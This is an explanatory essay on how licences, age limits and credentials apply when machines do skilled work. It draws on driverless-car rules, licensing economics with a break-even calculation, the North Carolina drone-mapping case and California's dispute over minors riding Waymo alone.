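# Licences, age limits and professional credentials when AI does the work

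## What competence requirements are and the separate jobs they do

A competence requirement, sometimes called a competence gate, is a rule that only people who have passed a test, reached a certain age or completed training may do something or order it done. Examples include driving licences, medical licences, admission to the bar and the minimum age for making a binding contract. Legislators wrote most of these rules when only a human could do the skilled part of the work, but machines can now do it in some cases. Waymo completes more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat*.

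Suppose a blind adult, a fifteen-year-old and someone with a full driving licence each sit alone in such a car. What would a licence add in each case?

Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in a self-driving car through Austin, Texas, on 20 October 2015. Waymo (2023) counts him as the first person to ride in a fully autonomous vehicle with no human driver behind the wheel. According to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian pushing a stroller, and made left turns across oncoming traffic. No state would have let Mahan drive, but holding a licence would not have changed how the car drove.

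Waymo also lets passengers aged 13 to 17 ride alone in eight American cities if a parent links the teenager's account to their own. Problems on these rides may have little to do with steering. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reported that the company disabled a driverless taxi and alerted the police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it, behaviour that a road test does not screen for.

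The licensed driver has the skill to drive but may not use it, because Waymo's rules forbid riders to touch the driving controls. A licence does not improve the driving on any of the three rides. But if the car could return control to a passenger partway through the trip, the licence would matter, because only the licensed driver could take over.

### Licences, certifications and age limits

Official American definitions distinguish licences from certifications by who issues them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* defines a licence as a credential that a government agency awards and that gives its holder legal authority to work in an occupation. Cosmetologists and schoolteachers, for example, hold licences. A licence holder's scope of practice is the set of acts the licence permits. A non-governmental body awards a certification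 after an examination. It carries no legal authority, so a project manager without one may still manage projects. Licences and certifications both lapse unless the holder renews them. "Credential" is a broader term that also covers degrees and course certificates, which do not expire.

An age limit uses age as a stand-in for maturity or experience instead of testing each person, which would be expensive. As a result, some capable people have to wait and some incapable ones get through. Under graduated licensing, which mixes the two approaches, the authority grants privileges in stages and lifts supervision and restrictions as the holder gains experience.

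Many occupational licences include an age limit among their requirements. *Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson, 2023) separates American licensing requirements into fees, exams, minimum schooling and minimum age, and matches each state's rules to the careers of about 12,000 workers in 54 low- and middle-earning occupations. Workers were 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, less likely to move into an occupation where a licensing rule existed. Jackson traced the effect largely to fees, schooling and age thresholds. The number of exams was not a main cause, which suggests that the requirements keeping people out were mostly not the ones that test them. The sample excludes the highly paid professions, so the results may well differ for medicine or law.

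### How common licensing is

About 35 million employed Americans, or 21.6%, hold a licence, and another 2.5% hold only a certification, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay on laws that reserve work for people, gives a similar figure of around a fifth of all jobs. Kleiner and Krueger's own national survey, reported in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), found a higher share, with 29% of workers licensed and 35% either licensed or certified by the government. Jackson compares the 29% with roughly 5% in the 1950s.

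The 29% and 21.6% figures come from different surveys and do not show a decline. The Bureau's 21.6% counts anyone with an active government licence, including a computer technician who holds a real-estate licence for a second job. The 29%, as Jackson describes it, covers only workers who must have a licence to do their present job. The Bureau's broader definition should produce the larger figure, but its figure is smaller, probably because of other differences between the surveys. The Bureau warns against comparing its figures directly with anyone else's because answers vary with the wording of the question, the other questions around it, the use of telephone, paper or an interviewer, and the population surveyed.

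The definitions of certification also differ. Kleiner and Krueger's 35% includes certification by government, whereas the Bureau uses the term only for credentials from private bodies, so its combined total of 24.0% measures something different. The Bureau's follow-up question asks whether the worker's job requires the credential, but it doesn't separate legal requirements from an employer's own.

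The share of workers who hold a licence also varies widely around the average. It is 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians, 59.8% in legal occupations, 48.3% in education and 6.4% in computing. These figures all understate the reach of competence requirements in the broad sense, because the Bureau counts commercial driving licences but not ordinary ones, and no survey of workers captures the age limits that apply to passengers, patients and customers.

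### Four roles, and the levels of driving automation

Someone who drives alone to work chooses the destination, steers, watches for mistakes and deals with whatever goes wrong. Automation divides these tasks among several parties, and it helps to have a name for each:

- The performer carries out the task, and may be a human or a machine.
- The fallback operator is a person who must take over when the machine stops or asks for help.
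- The supervisor checks or directs the machine's work without doing it. A supervisory certification is a formal qualification or approval to oversee work, as distinct from one to perform it.
- The principal is the person for whom, and on whose instructions, the performer acts: a passenger, a patient, a client.

Whatever skill or judgement a human still needs once the machine performs the task is the residual competence.

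Mahan was the principal on both of his rides, but only the first had a fallback operator in the car. In 2012 he sat in the driver's seat of a Google Prius with a trained test driver on board and a police escort. In 2015 the test driver watched from the sidewalk.

Engineers mark the same change with a scale. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference from the engineering standards body SAE, sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2 the system only supports a human driver, and from Level 3 upwards it does the driving itself. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere and in any conditions, which no car can do yet.

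For licensing, the important distinction is between Levels 3 and 4, which CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes as largely a difference in fallback. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and hands control back when those conditions end or something fails. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system for slow, dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins, the car alerts the driver early enough for them to resume driving. The person in the seat therefore has duties even while the car is driving itself. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces a role table in which this "fallback-ready user" must stay receptive to a request to intervene, notice vehicle failures that affect the driving, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a "minimal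 risk condition", usually a safe stop.

A Level 4 car reaches that condition by itself. It works only within approved limits, such as a mapped service area, but inside them it never needs a passenger to drive. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, so passengers like Mahan can ride alone.

### Seven jobs that one requirement can do

Lawmakers seldom say which purpose a requirement serves, and often it serves several. At least seven are worth keeping apart.

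- It can screen for skill. A road test keeps people who cannot brake or merge safely from driving alone.
- It can supply a fallback operator. When the National Federation of the Blind's writer first tried a Waymo car in Arizona in 2016, state law still required a licensed driver in the front seat, although that driver's hands were off the wheel.
- It can supply a checker. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, notes that the Tennessee Bar Association tells lawyers to verify what AI tools produce and to supervise their use.
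- It can ensure that whoever makes a decision is able to consent to it. A surgeon usually needs a parent's agreement before operating on a young child, because the law presumes that the child cannot weigh the risks.
- It can provide someone to discipline or sue. A medical board can suspend a doctor whose prescribing harms patients, and the threat reaches a named person with a career to lose.
- It can protect the young. Waymo carries children under 13 only with an adult, although a twelve-year-old passenger has no more driving to do than a forty-year-old.
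- It can restrict competition. According to Rinehart, a federal court upheld a North Carolina rule under which drone operators who sell maps and models are practising "surveying" without a licence, and whatever the rule's purpose, it leaves that market to licensed surveyors.

The last of these is the most disputed, though both sides can be right about the same licence. In Jackson's summary, advocates say licensing reduces risks to consumers and raises quality, for which the evidence is mixed, while opponents see a needless barrier and, in some cases, practitioners seeking private gain.

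### How the law reserves a place for humans

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, focuses on legal form. The essay replies to an op-ed by Mark Zuckerberg imagining a world where everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Rinehart asks what good such a lawyer is when a human attorney has to file the motion, and describes five ways American law gives people a privileged position. Each can do more than one of the seven jobs.

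| Rinehart's category | Rinehart's example | Jobs it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Occupational licences | Screen for skill; provide someone to discipline; restrict competition |
| Humans must be involved | Two crew members on US freight trains | Supply a fallback operator or a checker; shield existing jobs |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis after an AI system has summarised the evidence | Supply a checker; provide someone to sue |
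| Who controls the machine | Pilot and copilot on an airliner that often flies on automation | Supply a fallback operator and a checker |
| Who bears responsibility | Corporate officers certify regulatory filings; broker-dealers supervise trading algorithms | Provide someone to discipline or sue; supply a checker |

Rinehart calls the first category the strongest form of exclusion, because a machine cannot qualify for the licence however well it performs. In the other categories, a machine may do nearly all the work as long as a person holds the post or signs the result.

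The table doesn't include two of the seven jobs, ensuring consent and protecting the young. Rinehart's categories concern the people who supply a service or are responsible for it, whereas these two jobs concern the principal, the person who asks for it. Anyone who considers only the supply side when arguing about automation will overlook these jobs, which are the ones at issue when a fifteen-year-old gets into a driverless taxi.

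Some of Rinehart's examples, however, require a human without requiring competence. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to keep at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts, but the rule does not specify what the staff must know. Seven states passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement. Competence is harder to ignore in these decisions, because a reviewer who cannot judge a claim can do little more than sign off on it.

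This suggests that a competence requirement rests on several grounds and that AI removes only some of them, which evidence can test. If so, a legislator who abolishes a whole requirement because AI now has the skill may also remove the person who checks the work or is responsible for it. A profession could make the opposite mistake, defending the whole requirement on the one ground that remains and keeping years of training in place just so that someone can be held liable.

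A doctor's licence both screens for skill and establishes who is responsible for a wrong prescription. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would separate these jobs. As Workman describes it, the bill would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the system as a medical device and the state permits it. The screen for skill would move from the prescriber to the product, but the bill does not specify who would be responsible for a wrong prescription.

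Keeping requirements bundled has some advantages. A single licence is easy for a police officer or a pharmacist to check. Seven separate rules, each fitted to its purpose, would be harder to write and enforce, and some would have gaps. Whether this simplicity justifies keeping a requirement whole depends on how much of its purpose the machine now fulfils, and on how heavily the rest burdens the people it excludes.

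## What a licence screens for, and when the screen stops being worth its cost

Most people who hire an electrician cannot tell good wiring from bad, and may find out only when something fails. The economic case for licensing starts from this problem, that sellers know more than buyers about the quality of the work.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used secondhand cars to explain what such a gap does to a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars would rather keep them than sell at that price, so average quality falls, buyers lower their offers and more sellers of good cars leave. In the extreme case trade stops, even though plenty of buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car.

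Leland showed in 1979 that quality can deteriorate in this way wherever buyers know less than sellers, and examined minimum standards, including licences, as a remedy. A standard removes the worst sellers, which raises average quality and lets better sellers charge enough to stay in the market. Leland found that this makes people better off in some markets but not all, and that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the lemons problem is general but concluded that it does not by itself justify licensing.

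Most licences regulate the worker's training rather than the finished work. The economist Carl Shapiro explained in 1986 that this might still help because a trained worker needs less effort to do a job well, so compulsory training makes good work cheaper to supply. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea with a model in which a licence raises prices for everyone. All buyers lose if they can see quality in advance. If they cannot, a well-chosen standard benefits those who care most about quality, at the expense of those who would have settled for something cheaper.

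The model also suggests that automation can make licences less useful. A licence is useful because sellers differ in ability, and they differ less if they all use the same machine for the skilled part of the work. Buyers may be no better at judging the machine than at judging an electrician, but one test of the machine could replace thousands of tests of the people who use it. This is the idea behind proposals to license AI systems.

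### The case against licensing

Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that even doctors should not need a licence to practise, because voluntary certification would give patients the same information and leave them free to hire someone uncertified. He also distrusted the people who run licensing, since members of a profession usually control entry to it and earn more when fewer people get in. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an early chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, cited informal evidence that officials administered these laws to raise practitioners' incomes, and noted that complaints about unlicensed workers did not come from consumers.

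The history of licensing gives some support to both sides. Carollo and colleagues traced state laws on more than 200 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States licensed occupations earlier, and more often, where bad work could plausibly endanger the public, as the lemons argument predicts. But after an occupation's members formed a state association, the chance of a licensing law rose by about 15 percentage points within five years. A law can protect both consumers and incumbents, so we can't tell from a licence's origins whether it is worth having.

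### Evidence on prices, jobs and quality

Kleiner and Soltas (2019), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh the benefits of licensing against its costs. They studied occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. They used a government household survey to find the share of workers in each occupation and state who had a licence. Where that share was high, they compared pay and employment with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. This method removes differences that affect a whole state or a whole occupation. It assumes that the remaining variation in licensing is arbitrary, which would be wrong if states tend to license an occupation for reasons that also affect how many people work in it.

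Moving from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduced employment in the occupation by 29%. Average schooling rose by about 0.4 years, and young workers' entry into the occupation was delayed by much more than the extra schooling would explain.

Kleiner and Soltas used people's responses to licensing to turn these figures into gains and losses. If a licence is a good bargain for workers, more of them should choose the occupation. If it improves the service by more than it raises the price, buyers should spend more on it. They estimated that licensing destroyed about 12% of the total value that workers and buyers get from the occupation, and that workers bore 70% of the loss. Buyers valued the licensed service more, enough to offset 80% of the price increase. Workers recovered only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

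These results cover occupations that some states license and others do not. They do not apply to doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses, and the data are too thin to judge any single occupation. The calculation also assumes that bad work harms only the buyer and that buyers judge the value of training correctly. Kleiner and Soltas give construction as a case where the first assumption may fail, because some of the danger falls on passers-by. The second assumption is also questionable, since the usual reason for a licence is that buyers judge quality badly.

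Direct measures of quality avoid that difficulty, but their results are mixed. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues compared American states that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7%.

Kleiner, Marier and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), which concerns nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can do much of a family doctor's work. States differ in how freely these nurses may prescribe. Stricter limits raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, and the researchers found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a large online marketplace for home repairs in *Consumer Protection in an Online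 World* (2020). Customers gave more weight to reviews and prices than to whether a worker had a verified licence. Stricter state rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but customers were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the site again.

The three studies conflict less than they first appear to. The midwifery laws set a standard for work in which mistakes could kill, and some midwives had little formal training. The limits on nurse practitioners restricted people who already had years of training. The midwifery laws could plausibly have saved lives while the nurse practitioner limits mostly raised prices. The results also depend on what was measured. Slightly worse check-ups may not show up in infant mortality, and customers' star ratings reveal little about faults inside a wall. The repair study is therefore good evidence that customers notice no improvement,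 but weaker evidence that the work is no better.

### A break-even test

All of these studies concern work that people do themselves. Once a machine does most of the work, a requirement that used to be worthwhile may no longer be, and we can calculate when with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a machine performs N tasks a year. In most of them the outcome is the same whoever is present, but in a fraction r, the residual share, a human's skill still changes it. In those cases an unlicensed person fails at rate u and a licensed person at a lower rate q, and each failure causes a loss L.

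Without the requirement there are N × r × u failures a year in the residual cases, and with it there are N × r × q. The requirement therefore prevents N × r × (u − q) failures. If its total yearly cost is C, the skill screen pays only if

N × r × (u − q) × L > C

The break-even residual share is the value of r at which the two sides are equal:

r = C ÷ (N × (u − q) × L)

Two of these quantities are easy to get wrong. The first is u, the failure rate of the people who would actually do the work if the law allowed it. Employers, insurers, customer reviews and the fear of lawsuits already keep out some incompetent people, so u may be close to q even when the licensing exam tests real skill. The second is C, which includes training time, exams, enforcement and the value of services that people go without because the price has risen. Adding the whole price rise to C would count some of the training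 twice, because part of the higher price repays workers for it.

In a hypothetical occupation with 100,000 tasks a year, unlicensed workers fail at 3% of tasks and licensed workers at 1%. Each failure costs $10,000, and licensing costs $4 million a year. When people do all the work, the licence prevents 2,000 failures a year worth $20 million, five times its cost. It breaks even when 20% of cases still depend on human skill, because it then prevents $4 million in losses. If the machine leaves only 5% of cases to human skill, the licence prevents 100 failures worth $1 million, which is less than it costs.

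| Illustrative case | r | u | q | Losses prevented | After the $4 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 100% | 3% | 1% | $20 million | +$16 million |
| Machine leaves 5% of cases, of ordinary difficulty | 5% | 3% | 1% | $1 million | −$3 million |
| Machine leaves the hardest 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% | $5 million | +$1 million |

The last row shows the main danger in applying the test too quickly. Machines tend to take the routine cases first, so the cases left to humans may be the hardest, and training may matter far more in them than it did on average. In the example, if unlicensed people fail in 15% of the hard cases and licensed people in 5%, the licence is worth requiring again, and the break-even residual share falls from 20% to 4%. Anyone who applies the old average failure rates to this harder mix of cases will abolish the requirement too soon. But the gap between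 licensed and unlicensed people could also shrink if the remaining cases are so hard, or so unlike anything in the training, that both groups fail nearly as often.

Automation can change N and C too. A cheaper service usually attracts more customers, and even a small share of a much larger number of tasks may be a lot. The cost rises with each task if the rule requires a licence holder on every one, but it need not if one licence holder can cover many.

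The average licence in the occupations that Kleiner and Soltas studied already failed a comparable test of whether it did more good than harm, before any of the work was automated. Those licences would become worthwhile only if automation left humans with much harder cases.

The test also applies only to screening for skill. A requirement that fails it can still be worth keeping for the sake of consent or accountability, although a less burdensome rule might work equally well.

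### A surveyor's licence for a drone operator

The North Carolina drone case shows what can happen when a regulator applies an old requirement to new technology. Rinehart uses it as an example of courts resisting automation. Judge Wynn (2024) set out the facts for a federal appeals court in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*.

Michael Jones had worked in welding and information technology before learning drone photography from the internet. He passed a federal exam to fly the drone and set up a one-man company in 2017. The services he advertised included orthomosaic maps, which software makes by combining many overlapping photographs taken from directly above. A single aerial photograph is unreliable for measuring because the lens distorts it, but the software can triangulate any point that appears in several photographs. A builder can then use the map to measure distances or estimate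 how much gravel is in a heap. Jones told a local reporter, whom the Institute for Justice quotes, that a drone could collect data in ten minutes that might take a crew several hours.

The state board that licenses surveyors opened an investigation in December 2018. Fortune (2024) reported that Jones added a disclaimer to his website saying the maps were no substitute for the surveys that mortgages, title insurance and land-use applications require. In June 2019 the board still told him that he was surveying without a licence, which can be a crime. Someone with a high-school diploma and no surveying degree can get a licence only after nine years' experience under a practising surveyor, or seven and an apprenticeship, and must pass at least two exams. Jones stopped developing the mapping business. In 2021 he sued, represented by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that challenges licensing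 rules nationwide. His lawyers argued that a map is information and that requiring a licence restricted his freedom of speech.

The appeals court ruled for the board in May 2024. Judge Wynn held that the law regulates professional conduct and affects speech only incidentally. The state therefore had to show that the rule reasonably fit a substantial interest, and it did not need specific evidence to do so. The same court had earlier struck down a licence for tour guides in Charleston, but Wynn distinguished tours from maps because a wrong measurement has economic and legal consequences. A customer might buy the wrong amount of fencing, or build on a neighbour's land. The opinion cites a Massachusetts case in which a court ordered part of a condominium building removed because it crossed the boundary by 13.2 inches.

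One exchange came close to Akerlof's argument. A lawyer asked Jones's expert witness what, without the law, would protect clients from an incompetent mapmaker. "That's up to the client," the expert replied, and agreed that this meant "buyer beware". Wynn wrote in the opinion that the Constitution does not require a state to accept that view. Wynn conceded that a disclaimer might have met the state's concerns, but the state was free to choose a stricter rule.

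Jones's lawyers thought the rule no longer had anything to do with surveying. Their *Petition for Rehearing* (Guidry, Gedge and Knight, 2026) includes two aerial images that Jones might sell. He could lawfully share the first, but sharing the second would be a crime because it has a scale bar in the corner. The lawyers added that some states require a licence only for projects that affect property rights, and that Jones did not want to set boundary markers or certify plans.

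On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, after scheduling it for private discussion seven times, according to Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rejects NC drone company owner's licensing dispute*. Three weeks earlier it had decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, a dispute over what counsellors may say in talk therapy. Suderman (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, describes it as an 8–1 ruling that lower courts had not examined such restrictions rigorously enough. Jones's lawyers asked the justices to send his case back to be reconsidered in light of *Chiles*, but the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 15 June records that they refused. The appeals court's ruling stands, though the justices explained neither refusal. CLEAR's *North Carolina case on drone mapping license* concludes that the wider question of when licensed work counts as speech remains open.

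The courts decided that North Carolina may require a surveyor's licence for these maps. They did not have to decide whether the requirement is worth its cost. The ruling did not depend on how often drone maps are wrong or how much a surveyor's training would improve them, and nobody measured u − q for the break-even test.

The loss from an error, L, also varies a great deal with how the customer uses the map. A boundary mistake is expensive to undo and can harm a neighbour who never hired anyone, while a mistake about the size of a gravel heap costs less and falls mostly on the customer who chose the cheap map. Requiring a licence only for boundary work would probably keep most of the protection and exclude far fewer people. The board could reply that customers may ignore a disclaimer and use a cheap map to place a fence, and that a rule about measurable data is easier to enforce than one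 about a buyer's intentions. Wynn also argues for the broad rule on the ground that people need an incentive to go through a surveyor's long training. That matters if the hard cases will still need surveyors, but an established profession could use the same argument to keep out almost any cheaper competitor.

### Should AI mean less licensing?

Edward Timmons and Clay Routledge of the Archbridge Institute, a think tank that favours fewer licensing rules, argue that it should. They cite polls in which 71% of Americans worry that AI will put too many people out of work permanently and 61% want the government to regulate AI for economic stability. They write that anxious people look for protection, but that more regulation would make it harder for workers to adapt, and that licensing reform is a good place to start removing barriers. Jackson's finding that workers move less often into licensed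 occupations supports their point about mobility. But this argument is separate from the one about machine skill. Someone who loses an office job to AI and wants to become an electrician would benefit from easier entry whether or not AI can do any wiring, and their customers would still want the work to be safe.

Frank Pasquale and Sandeep Vaheesan defend licensing in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of legal scholars critical of free-market approaches to law. They point out that patients and legal clients often cannot fully assess a service even after receiving it, and that an untrained plumber can flood a whole apartment building. They also defend licensing's effect on pay. As unions have declined, they argue, limits on entry have become one of the few sources of bargaining power workers have left,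 and higher pay may attract more committed people. They ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers earning $10,000 a year than with 50 earning $20,000.

Total pay is $1 million in both towns, so the licence in this example raises the income of 50 people by taking work away from 50 others. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that workers bear 70% of the loss from licensing, which suggests that workers as a group often end up worse off. Those already in the occupation can still gain, particularly since new licensing laws often exempt them from the training.

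In *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)*, Pasquale and Vaheesan call the evidence against licensing thin and argue that some occupations need more licensing. They point to 43 deaths over ten years in unlicensed day-care facilities in Virginia. Estimating how many lives a licence would have saved would also require the death rate in licensed facilities. Pasquale and Vaheesan accept that some requirements harm marginalised groups, and they ask critics to examine occupations one at a time before dismissing licences as excessive. The break-even test also has to be applied to each occupation separately, because r, u and q vary between occupations.

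AI weakens their argument about bargaining power the least. That argument never depended on the licence holder being more skilled than the alternative, and it may appeal to more people as machines threaten wages. But a licence kept for that purpose protects only workers who already have one and shuts out the displaced workers whom Timmons and Routledge want to help.

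## Driverless cars: the driving licence goes and an age limit takes its place

A Level 4 car never needs a passenger to take over, so the residual share in the break-even test is zero, and requiring passengers to hold a licence fails the test even if the burden is small. Most American states with rules for such cars have dropped the requirement. Lawmakers have gone further in giving up a skill requirement for driving than for any other activity so far, so we can see which rules they kept or added once the skill no longer mattered.

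### Which states still want a licensed driver

The counts below come from the July 2026 table of state rules in *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers.

| Rule for a Level 4 car | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| No licensed driver needed | 26 | Alabama, Arizona, California, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Michigan, Mississippi, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Washington, West Virginia |
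| Licensed driver needed in the vehicle | 5 | Hawaii, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Vermont |
| Licensed driver needed for an initial period | 2 | Arkansas (6 months), Kansas (12 months) |
| Rules for one narrow pilot programme only | 1 | Virginia |
| Rules that do not address the licence | 2 | Colorado, Montana |
| No specific rules | 14 | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming |

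The rules vary among the 26 states. Maine, Ohio and Washington allow only testing, Louisiana's rule covers only commercial vehicles, and IIHS writes that Michigan "appears" not to require a licensed driver. In twelve of the 26, the waiver as IIHS words it covers only a driver or operator inside the vehicle, which still allows for rules about staff who assist the car remotely.

The five states that require a licensed driver all limit companies to testing. No state in the table allows general driverless service while requiring a licensed driver on board indefinitely. It is consistent to require a licensed driver for testing but not for general service, because a test driver is there to catch the mistakes of an unproven system.

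Arkansas and Kansas require a licensed driver for an initial period, then drop the requirement. In Kansas, the driver must be in the vehicle for the first 12 months, unless it carries no people or has no manual controls. The exception for vehicles without controls makes sense only if the driver is there to take over. Both states treat the machine a little like a learner who needs a qualified person alongside. But as IIHS summarises them, the periods depend only on elapsed time, so a company could complete one with hardly any driving.

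Many states also require extra insurance. California, Nevada and New Mexico require at least $5 million of liability cover for a Level 4 car, while Texas requires no more than for an ordinary car. Insurance lets an injured person recover money when there is no driver to sue, though it doesn't screen for skill.

### The disability argument

Requiring a licence to use a fully automated car excludes the people who would gain most from one. Giudice and Fink made this argument in *Federal Accessibility Standards for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* in December 2021, when by their count ten states required an ordinary licence even in a car that no passenger could drive. They wrote that nearly 26 million Americans have disabilities that limit travel, and that an estimated 600,000 older adults stop driving each year. Some of the 26 million presumably still drive, so a licence rule would not exclude all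 of them, but it would still exclude a great many.

Giudice and Fink accepted that lawmakers meant these rules as a safeguard while cars were only partly automated. A licence still has a purpose at Level 3, where a person may have to take over. But they pointed out that the rules hinder research with people who have no licence. That objection applies to the five remaining states, where a blind volunteer can try a driverless car only with a licensed person on board. Researchers there can't observe how blind passengers manage alone.

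A road test is a poor check of whether somebody can deal with a breakdown or a crash, though a defender of the licence might argue that somebody in the car should be able to. Many people who would fail the test can call for help and get out of a car. Giudice and Fink would use federal accessibility standards to put the burden on the vehicle rather than the passenger.

### North Carolina's section 20-401

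North Carolina gave up the driving licence for driverless cars in 2017, before any company was selling rides in them. Under North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulation of fully autonomous vehicles*, section 20-401 of the state's statutes, the operator of a fully autonomous vehicle needs no licence while the automated system is engaged. The rest of the section reassigns the other duties of a human driver:

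- The vehicle must be able to obey traffic law and to reach a minimal risk condition, and it must carry insurance.
- The registered owner is responsible for moving violations.
- After a crash, the vehicle or its operator must promptly contact the police, call for medical help if appropriate, and stay at or near the scene.
- A parent or guardian is responsible if a child rides without the proper restraint or in the open bed of a pickup.
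- A parent or guardian may not knowingly let a child under 12 ride without the supervision of someone aged 18 or over.

A twelve-year-old may ride alone, but an eleven-year-old needs a supervising adult. The adult doesn't need a licence either. An 18-year-old who has never driven may supervise, but a 17-year-old who drives every day may not, so the age rule cannot be a test of driving skill.

The legislature put the duty to supervise on parents, not on the company. A company that carries an unaccompanied ten-year-old does not break this rule, and neither does a parent whose child orders a ride in secret.

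### What a minimum age tests

The statute gives no reason for setting the limit at 12. But a parent or taxi driver does several things for a child besides driving, and an age limit makes most sense as a rough test of whether the child can manage without that help.

One is coping when something goes wrong. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for money, that a backlog formed because the cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm it was safe to proceed. He said some passengers could not complete their trips (transcript, CPUC, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026). An adult in a car that has stopped at a dark junction can decide whether to stay inside, walk or phone someone. A fifteen-year-old probably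 can too, but a six-year-old cannot.

The passenger also has to get out safely. The car may stop on a busy street or some way from the door, leaving them to check for bicycles, cross the road and find the entrance.

Young children also need someone to take charge of them from door to door. Uber described such a case in a 2016 plan, included in the Service Employees International Union's set of exhibits, *Appendix to Complaint* (2026). Uber's California drivers were not supposed to carry unaccompanied minors. But a driver who found one waiting late in the day or in a worrying neighbourhood might reasonably decide to take them anyway and report the trip afterwards. In a driverless car, only remote staff could make that decision.

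A human driver can also tell passengers to behave. In *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended* (Pearl, 2026), a witness described young people, including a boy who looked eight or nine, hanging out of the windows of a moving Waymo in Santa Monica on 19 June 2026.

Age is a crude measure of all these abilities, and the limits vary widely. North Carolina's is 12, Waymo's teen accounts now start at 13, and California's is 18. Nobody seems to have derived any of these from data. A direct test of how passengers handle an emergency would be fairer to a mature ten-year-old. But an age limit excludes people only until they reach it, whereas some disabled adults would fail the test and again be excluded, after the end of the licence requirement had let them ride.

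### California's dispute over children riding alone

California had an age limit for riding alone before it had driverless taxis, and kept it when the driver was removed. The exhibits in the union's appendix show that by 2016 the state barred Uber and Lyft drivers from carrying unaccompanied minors, although a company could seek approval for a service meant for them. Uber resisted checking each rider's age. It argued that many people have no photo identification, and that the CPUC had known since at least 1990 that limousines sometimes carried unaccompanied minors, especially in prom season, but had not ordered age checks.

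In November 2020 the CPUC applied a version of this limit to driverless services. A company must ensure that only people aged 18 or over can charter its cars, according to the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026). Unlike North Carolina's rule, which binds the parent, this one binds the company.

Many parents ignored the rule. Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult* (2026), a reprint from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, describes a 15-year-old whose parents could not drive her across the city one Saturday evening. They put the Waymo app on her phone, linked it to her father's account and paid $39.75 for the ride. Another mother relied on the cars for a 14-year-old and an 11-year-old. Parents risked losing their accounts but had found that Waymo was unlikely to catch them. The cars have interior cameras, but the company says it tries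 to respect customers' privacy, and enforcement depends partly on honesty.

The same kind of trip was allowed in Phoenix, where Waymo introduced accounts for riders aged 14 to 17 in July 2025. Each account is linked to a parent or guardian who can follow the trip. Waymo said hundreds of Phoenix families used them each week. A linked account does part of an accompanying adult's job, because a parent has agreed to the arrangement and knows where the car is, but the parent can't help the teenager get out of the car. In California, a parent who lends a teenager an adult account may also be able to follow the ride, but Waymo has no reliable way of knowing that the passenger is under 18.

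The California Gig Workers Union, an SEIU affiliate that represents Uber and Lyft drivers, filed a complaint against Waymo with the CPUC in March 2026. The union announced the complaint on 17 March, and the CPUC's record dates the filing to 27 March. According to SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo*, the union wanted the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit until the company complied, fine it for past violations, fine it $5,000 for each future one, and make it verify riders' ages. One driver said in Stone (2026), *Rideshare drivers say Waymo is giving rides to unaccompanied kids*, "They should follow the same rule that we follow!"

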